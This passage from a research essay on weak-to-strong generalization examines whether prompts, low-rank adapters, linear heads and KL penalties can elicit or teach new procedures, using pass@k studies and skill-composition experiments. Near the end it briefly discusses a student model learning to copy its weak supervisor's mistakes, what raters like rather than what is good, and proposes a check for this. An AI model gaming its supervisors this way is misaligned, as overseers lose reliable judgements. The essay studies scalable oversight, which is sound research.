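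Yet LoRA scored about 21 percentage points higher on their tasks, on average, in tests with few training examples. A larger internal change is therefore not a sign of better learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off in the formula above. When a is large, the prefix outweighs the question, and when a is small, the prefix has little effect.

Their result corrects the explanation more than the conclusion. They tested classification and similar tasks, and a language model probably already has most of the skills these require. The model that failed at counting in Petrov and colleagues' experiment had 40 layers, so depth alone didn't make the prefix work. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far results from such toy models apply to large pretrained ones.

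Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit without looking at attention at all. They treat a pretrained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which starts with a prior probability for each task in its pretraining data and updates it on the prompt:

probability of a task given the prompt ∝ probability of the prompt given the task × prior probability of the task

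A long enough prompt can single out any one task with a prior above zero, but no prompt can raise a prior of zero. This limit matters only for substantially novel tasks, which need behaviour unlike what any pretraining task needs.

Prompts can also fail when a model already has all the parts a task needs. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. A trained prompt adapted them almost perfectly to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt could adapt them fully to an even mix of 20% coins and 80% coins, because any series of tosses makes only one bias most likely. Training the weights could solve the problem.

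Nobody knows exactly which tasks have a prior of zero for a large language model, and Genewein and colleagues say it may be hard to decide what counts as substantially novel. Other theorems show how much the power of prompting depends on the starting model. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that a specially built transformer can approximate any function from a very broad class, given the right trained prompt. They also construct simple datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot fit with a prompt of any length.

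Text prompts have further limits. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prompts much shorter than the task rarely make an unsolvable task solvable. Prompts much longer than the task tend to produce the same answer to every question of the same length. But the paper also cites a proof that, with a suitably built transformer, prompts can specify any computable function, much as programs do for a general-purpose computer.

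Capable language models are presumably somewhere between a one-layer transformer and a general-purpose computer. They can follow written instructions, so a prompt that explains carrying and lists the base-7 digit products might break a procedure the model has no existing parts for into easy steps. The limits on prompting probably matter less as models get better at following instructions.

### What low-rank adapters can represent

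An adapter can change the attention pattern and everything else a layer computes. Zeng and Lee (2023) prove that LoRA can make a frozen, fully connected network reproduce any smaller target network exactly, under a mild assumption, if

rank ≥ width of the frozen network × (depth of the target / depth of the frozen network)

For example, if the frozen network has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the target has 4 layers, a rank of 512 is enough. Roughly, eight frozen layers stand in for each target layer, and eight changes of rank 512 can add up to one of rank 4,096.

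At rank 512, the adapter in the theorem has a quarter as many weights as the frozen network and twice as many as a 4-layer target of the same width. It is big enough to more or less build the target by itself, whatever the frozen network has learned, so the theorem is little evidence about elicitation. It does show that low rank doesn't rule out new computation in principle, even when the frozen network contains none of the parts.

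Zeng and Lee don't address whether training would find the right adapter or how many examples it would need. The rank they give is always enough, but a particular task may need far less, as the counting experiment shows.

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, considers the number of examples in a simpler setting with one frozen matrix. If the rank is lower than the task requires, some error remains however much data there is. Otherwise the error shrinks roughly in proportion to rank × width / number of examples. A new procedure that needs a high rank would therefore need more correct examples as well. (Two of the paper's results for unnecessarily high ranks seem to contradict each other, so its advice against them is less certain.)

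### Depth and written reasoning

Zeng and Lee's theorem covers only targets no deeper than the frozen network. Depth matters because each layer needs the previous layer's output, so a 32-layer model runs 32 layers in sequence for every token it produces. An adapter changes what the layers compute but doesn't add layers. A prompt gives the layers more input, and a linear head adds one simple step at the end.

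Suppose a procedure has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one, and there is no shortcut. A 32-layer model that can do only a few steps per layer can't finish it in a single pass. Multiplication is a weaker example, because a model could compute many of the digit products in parallel. A better example would be squaring a number and reversing its digits, then repeating both operations on the result hundreds of times.

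Full fine-tuning doesn't add layers either, so the depth limit lowers the full ceiling as well as the restricted one. That's why it doesn't count as a capacity loss from the restriction.

Written reasoning gets around the limit. A language model produces a token, adds it to its input and runs again, so a 32-layer model that writes N tokens can perform up to 32N layers in sequence. A 10-token answer allows 320, and a 1,000-token solution allows 32,000. Only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits at a time, so the model has to write its intermediate results down. (Later tokens can also use stored activations from earlier ones, but only in deeper layers than the ones that produced them.)

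A small change to a model can have a large effect on what it computes. If an update only makes the model write 1,000 tokens instead of 10, the model can run a hundred times as many layers in sequence, and may reach a result that no single pass could produce. The 13-parameter update by Morris and colleagues may have worked partly in this way. The logistic relationship in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also held for reasoning models and for models given more computation when answering.

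Training elicits an unused skill if the model would already have written the same solution when asked to work step by step. If no ordinary prompt would have produced the solution, the training update created a new combination of steps, even if the update was small. In both cases, the model must be able to do each step in a single forward pass, reliably enough that errors don't accumulate.

### What each restriction rules out

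The table shows which of the four problems each kind of training can fix.

| What trains | Readable answer | Unused skill | New combination | No existing parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head, same prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prompt or prefix | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Low-rank adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training finds it | Sometimes, with enough rank and data |

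The RoBERTa experiments suggest that a head alone can't get a model to use a skill it has but isn't using, while a head combined with a better prompt can. The entries for prompts and prefixes are the least certain because they rest mainly on toy models and idealised theory.

A KL penalty doesn't fit into the table because its effect depends on how often the starting model already gives the right answer, not on why it fails. The penalty can block a skill that the model has but almost never shows, such as one behind a password, and it can also block a new combination of skills. In the 2,000-step calculation, the starting model succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would succeed only about 0.004% of the time, although making each step slightly more reliable would be enough to raise the success rate to 13.5%.

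## Could a restricted student master a superhuman task that needs new computation?

A restricted student might master such a task, but probably not from weak labels alone. Adapters can teach a model new procedures, and reinforcement learning with correct rewards has taught models to combine skills in ways they almost never did before. The bigger obstacle is the weak supervisor, whose wrong approvals can easily outnumber the student's first rare successes. Building the ability with a trustworthy signal first and restricting only the later training on weak labels looks more promising, but no published experiment seems to have tested that whole plan.

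### The pessimistic argument

The case against restriction can be put in three steps:

1. Some superhuman tasks need a procedure that the pretrained model doesn't carry out.
2. Restricted training can't install a procedure that the model lacks.
3. A restricted student therefore can't master those tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't yet justify preferring full fine-tuning. A supervisor who can't do the task can't demonstrate the procedure, so full fine-tuning on that supervisor's labels may fail too. Lifting the restriction helps only if the weak labels contain enough information to teach the procedure.

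### Do superhuman tasks need new procedures?

Burns and colleagues describe a weakness in their experiments that they call pretraining leakage. Their models learned from text written by people, which already contains examples of human-level performance on many of the test tasks. Simple science questions like those in one of their datasets very probably appear in the pretraining data in some form. The weak supervisor then only has to point the student towards behaviour already in that data.

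Nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to read. A future model might acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning instead, and weak labels may not elicit those as easily. Success on present tasks could therefore overstate later success. Burns and colleagues guess that pretraining leakage inflates results for prompting more than for fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best when the model already considers the right answer likely. For the same reason, leakage could inflate results for heads and very small adapters. Burns and colleagues' image experiment partly addresses the leakage concern, since its students saw no class labels in pretraining, but those students only had to sort pictures by features they already represented.

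The opposing view relies on the elicitation premise, which is that weak supervisors mostly need the student to make judgments a capable model presumably already has the knowledge to make, such as whether an answer is honest or some code is safe to run. This is fairly convincing for honesty, which depends on whether the model's answer matches what it has already worked out. It is less convincing for safety, because a ten-line program can behave in ways its author can't predict without running it, and judging a long plan may take more steps than writing it did.

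A task can also be superhuman without requiring new computation from the student. If, before any weak supervision, a model can prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, it already performs the necessary computation.

So the premise probably holds for some tasks but fails for many others. It is most worrying for judgements that need a long, specific calculation that the model's training has never required it to learn.

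### What repeated sampling suggests

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new procedures or only makes it use its existing ones more often. Much of the dispute concerns a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the model from before this training should match the trained model's score when k is large enough.

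Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems about images. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

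For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 5% of the problems with one attempt at each and 99.9% with 128. Suppose that after training it has a 90% chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the rest. Its score with one attempt rises to 54%, but it can't exceed 60% however many attempts it gets.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it got right, each with a success rate below 5%, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Coding shows the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. On the AIME24 competition, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

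Training a model on written solutions from a stronger model did extend what it could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Supervised training can evidently add procedures, but this method needs a teacher that already has them, and a weak supervisor doesn't have the procedures for a superhuman task.

Strozzi saw the same crossover in a model trained on its own correct programs, using only rank-16 LoRA adapters. Before this training, the model had already learned to write such programs from simpler examples. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

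| | Easier puzzles, 8 attempts | Easier puzzles, 64 attempts | Harder puzzles, 8 attempts | Harder puzzles, 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Self-training made the model more reliable but didn't expand the range of problems it could solve. Strozzi doesn't claim that this holds in general. The training kept only programs that the model had already found and a checker had confirmed, so it couldn't push the model towards programs it never wrote. The adapter may also have contributed to the limit, since the study had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

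### Gains beyond the starting model

Other experiments found gains that the starting model can't match with more attempts. ProRL (2025), from the NVIDIA team behind the long training runs described earlier, reported higher pass@k than the starting model at every number of attempts, and correct solutions to problems that the starting model never solved. Its training used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. Strozzi doubts how much a score of zero proves in such cases. Some of his puzzle types looked impossible when he had only three to five examples, but had success rates of 5–38% in larger samples.

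A cleaner test uses skills that can't have been in the pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than the two-function ones in its reinforcement learning. The ability to combine also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

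Yuan and colleagues also found that the model learned to combine functions only when the reinforcement learning problems required it, not when they used single functions. They argue that pass@k results like those above hold only where the starting model already does well with many attempts, which leaves little for training to add.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, went further and tried to teach a model a new kind of programming. They adapted a puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write the factory as a program in an invented language that has only two kinds of component. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the main set of problems, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red,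 blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs failed because there were none to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, in proportion to the number of test cases passed, before returning to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the model suddenly learned a working strategy, and it eventually solved all the test problems.

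This is hard to explain as a small increase in something the model already did, but zero successes in 12,800 attempts can't rule out a very low starting rate. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts would most likely show no success in that test. Training produces 768 programs per step by default, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so even such a rare success would turn up several times.

On a harder set of puzzles, the method raised partial credit a little before progress stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. In a separate experiment on simulating bouncing balls, a model trained on single features, such as gravity or a moving box, solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly.

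Results in mathematics are less favourable. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy above 69% on individual skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once, and accuracy on problems needing a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining two mathematical ideas tends to require a new step, whereas a programmer can often merge two pieces of working code. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports intermediate results on a game of building a target number from given ones. The models handled larger sets of numbers and solution structures absent from training, but remained unreliable on some deeply nested structures.

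### When a model has the parts but never combines them

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in where the models started. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this by controlling which skills three small models had before reinforcement learning. The problems used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 40718, the first gives 07184, and the second then gives 37184. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

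Qu gave the models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning. The figures for after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
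| Moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Moving and adding separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both separately, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both separately, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

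The fourth row is the most important. All three models could do both operations almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because a model has to produce a correct combination of the operations before it can be rewarded for one.

Gemma is probably not an exception to this, because its training logs suggest that reinforcement learning built on a rare ability it already had. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 21,000 attempts, assuming one success per solved problem. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would produce less than half a success on average, so Gemma's score of zero on the test is unsurprising.

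Other experiments also show that a few examples of combining skills can matter a lot. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous answer. After supervised training that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do every part. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on mixed insertions and deletions helped with multi-step problems, while practice on single ones gave little or no gain.

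This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, because their model needed no supervised examples of combinations. Their model may have produced a few correct combinations by itself, as Gemma did. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports teaching the parts first. Llama-3.2-1B reached 37% on unfamiliar combinations after supervised training on the basic skills and then reinforcement learning. Supervised training directly on combined problems gave better results on familiar combinations but worse results on unfamiliar ones.

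Qu's results also show that it is hard to establish that a model lacks a skill. The models in the third row learned to add 3 within longer solutions but got almost every problem wrong when asked only to add 3, so a test of the separate parts would have missed the skill.

### What a restriction would change

All these gains came from training on correct rewards or examples. They make it likely that training in general can teach a model new procedures, but the pessimistic argument is about restricted training, where the kind of restriction matters.

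The argument that a restricted student can't learn new computation holds for a linear head on fixed activations, since nothing before the head changes. It is too strong for adapters, because a small model has learned to count through a rank-1 LoRA. A harder procedure might need a higher rank, but there's no sign of a general barrier.

A KL penalty most severely limits the rare successes that reinforcement learning has to build on. If the starting model gives the correct answer once in 21,000 attempts, a penalty of β = 0.1 would cap its success rate after training at about 51%, and β = 0.2 would cap it at 0.7%. Gemma could therefore have achieved its gain under a light penalty but not a heavy one.

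Yue and colleagues ran the most direct test of a penalty in this dispute. They trained without a KL penalty, then added one with β = 0.001 for comparison. With the penalty, the trained model did about as well on one attempt but much worse when given 128. The effect probably depends on the details of training, since NVIDIA's long runs suggested that a pull towards the starting model preserves its variety. Their result is at least a warning that a score based on one attempt can miss the harm a penalty does.

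### Why weak rewards are worse than restrictions

A weak supervisor also rewards some wrong answers, which matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 20,000 attempts, and its supervisor approves every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. The supervisor then approves about 200 wrong answers for each correct one, so more than 99% of the rewards go to mistakes.

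Full fine-tuning doesn't help, because the correct answer earns the same reward as the 200 wrong answers that are also approved. A KL penalty doesn't help either. The best policy under the penalty raises the probability of every approved answer by the same factor, so wrong answers still outnumber correct ones by 200 to 1. At β = 0.1, almost all of the student's answers would be approved, but only about 0.5% would be correct.

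The same supervisor's rewards are much more accurate once the student is competent. If the student already gets half its answers right, the supervisor approves 10,000 correct answers and 100 wrong ones in 20,000 attempts, so 99% of its rewards go to correct answers.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the student may not learn any one mistake well if the wrong approvals are spread across many unrelated mistakes. A supervisor that consistently rewards the same mistake is more dangerous. Either way, the less often the student succeeds, the more accurate the supervisor has to be. But a supervisor of superhuman work will be least accurate where the student most needs help.

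### Building the ability first

Developers could instead split the training into two stages. They would first train the whole model with a signal they trust, such as program tests or checkable answers, until it can do the task or something close to it. They would then use weak labels to direct that ability, and restrict only this second stage. The restriction would not reduce the model's capacity in the first stage, and the second stage would only need to elicit what the model can already do.

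Burns and colleagues tried a similar method, generative fine-tuning, on the chat-preference task. Before training on any weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the chatbot answers, including those that people had ranked worst. This was meant to make the differences between answers more prominent in the model's activations. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points against a matched ceiling, and adding ideal early stopping brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on other tasks.

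But it supports only part of the plan. Predicting the answers probably made existing knowledge easier to use rather than adding a new procedure. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may be another form of leakage. They didn't test whether a restricted second stage would have kept the gain.

Yao and colleagues offer some theory about why the first stage matters. They study a student that must find one correct direction among d dimensions, for a concept with no simple trend to follow. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, a student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels and every weight free to change. With 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction is typically within about a degree of a right angle to the correct one, so the labels give the student almost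 no guidance toward it.

Pretraining can place the student much closer. If D is its distance from the correct direction, then within a certain region around that direction the training exerts

pull towards the truth ≥ μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student and φ limits how far the weak labels can misdirect it. The right-hand side is positive as long as D is larger than φ/μ. The student is therefore sure to improve until it gets about that close, after which the supervisor's bias can stop it. The region that Yao and colleagues can prove has a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the network, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

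In this theory, removing a restriction can't replace a good starting point, since the student that failed was unrestricted. The result doesn't show that a random start would still fail with far more data, and the theory represents a procedure very simply, as a single direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) reaches a compatible result for two-layer networks. A supervisor that specialises in one skill can bring it out without erasing others, provided pretraining has already stored the skills in separate parts of the network's representation.

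Experiments offer more practical encouragement. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on word problems with one to five steps, rewarding correct final answers in the right format, then tested them on longer problems. On problems with at least 11 steps, accuracy rose from 3% to 27% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 44% to 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. On another type of problem, which combines many quantities at once, the smaller model trained on up to 10 quantities and improved from 0% to 53% on problems with at least 16. Better formatting could explain some of the gains, but a trustworthy signal on easy problems clearly can help on harder ones.

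Training the models on problems in order of difficulty worked no better than training them on the same problems in random order. Reinforcement learning helped with harder problems mainly when a model already had some ability. Supervised training on written solutions sometimes made models worse at the harder problems.

The content of the first stage also matters. Sun and colleagues tried two preparatory courses of similar difficulty for their factory puzzles. The model almost completely mastered the main puzzles after a course on matching patterns, which also appear in those puzzles, but scored low after a course on reading colours as numbers. A developer preparing a model for a task that nobody can check may not know which checkable tasks are similar enough.

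### Two objections to building first

The plan needs a signal developers can trust, and outside mathematics, programming and games there often isn't one. No test suite can show whether a ten-year business strategy is wise or whether advice is good for the person who gets it. Real outcomes would eventually provide a signal, but they can take years and many other things affect them. Developers would have to train the ability on checkable tasks and hope it carries over to the rest. The experiments above suggest that this works fairly well for longer versions of a familiar problem, less reliably for new combinations, and hardly at all for problems that need a different kind of solution.

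This objection is weaker if the second stage only has to teach a judgement. A model could learn from automatic tests to write and analyse complicated programs, then learn from weak labels to report whether a program does what the user wanted. The tests don't measure what users want, but training on them might give the model most of the understanding it needs to make that judgement.

The first stage may also teach the model to predict its supervisor. Text from people contains their mistakes as well as their knowledge, and generative fine-tuning on chat answers could teach a model what raters tend to like as well as what makes an answer good. If both become easy to read from the activations, the student could learn to copy its supervisor through a small change that a restricted second stage would still allow.

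Training on program tests is safer in this respect because the tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the result, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about people in pretraining. Developers could check for the problem by training a head to predict the supervisor's mistakes on questions with known answers, once before the first stage and once after. If the second head is much more accurate, the first stage has made the supervisor easier to copy.

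### The experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would combine a skill that is missing from the starting model, weak labels, and a comparison between restricted and full training. It could work like this:

- Pretrain two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data leave out a chosen skill.
- Confirm that the skill is missing, using good prompts and many thousands of attempts.
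- Train a weak supervisor that is reliable on easy problems and makes systematic mistakes on hard ones.
- Train students from both copies on its labels, using a head, adapters of several ranks, a range of KL penalties and full fine-tuning.
- Repeat all of this with correct labels to separate the capacity loss from the supervision loss.

If the restricted students perform about as well as full fine-tuning when pretraining included the skill but far worse when it didn't, the pessimistic argument is right about restriction. If full fine-tuning also fails on weak labels but succeeds on correct ones, the supervisor is the main problem. If a well-tuned adapter performs about as well as full fine-tuning in every case, adapters don't have the limitation that the argument depends on. Another group of students could first learn the skill from correct rewards on easy problems, which would test the plan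 of building the skill first.

No published study seems to combine weak supervision, skills the model lacks, and a comparison of restricted training with full fine-tuning. Qu controlled which skills the models had, but used correct rewards and the same kind of reinforcement learning throughout. Petrov and colleagues compared prefixes, an adapter and full fine-tuning on skills that small transformers lacked, but used correct labels. Burns and colleagues trained image students on weak labels, but trained only heads.

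*Trust Functions* (2026) doesn't clearly show that a restricted student can master a task that needs new computation. Its students learned strategy games from weak labels through LoRA, and pretrained models scored almost zero on those games. But the pretrained models often failed to write a valid move, so their low scores don't show that they couldn't play. The weak supervisors also needed 10,000 puzzles with correct solutions before their labels were usable.

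A first experiment could use Qu's task, which would need little compute. Qwen3-1.7B solves 75% of the problems after practising both operations and seeing 300 mixed examples, so it could act as the weak supervisor. The student could be a larger model that has practised each operation separately but never produces a correct combination. The supervisor could either write solutions or just approve the student's own attempts. Approvals would be the more realistic test, because written solutions would show the student how to combine the operations, and a supervisor of superhuman work couldn't give that help.
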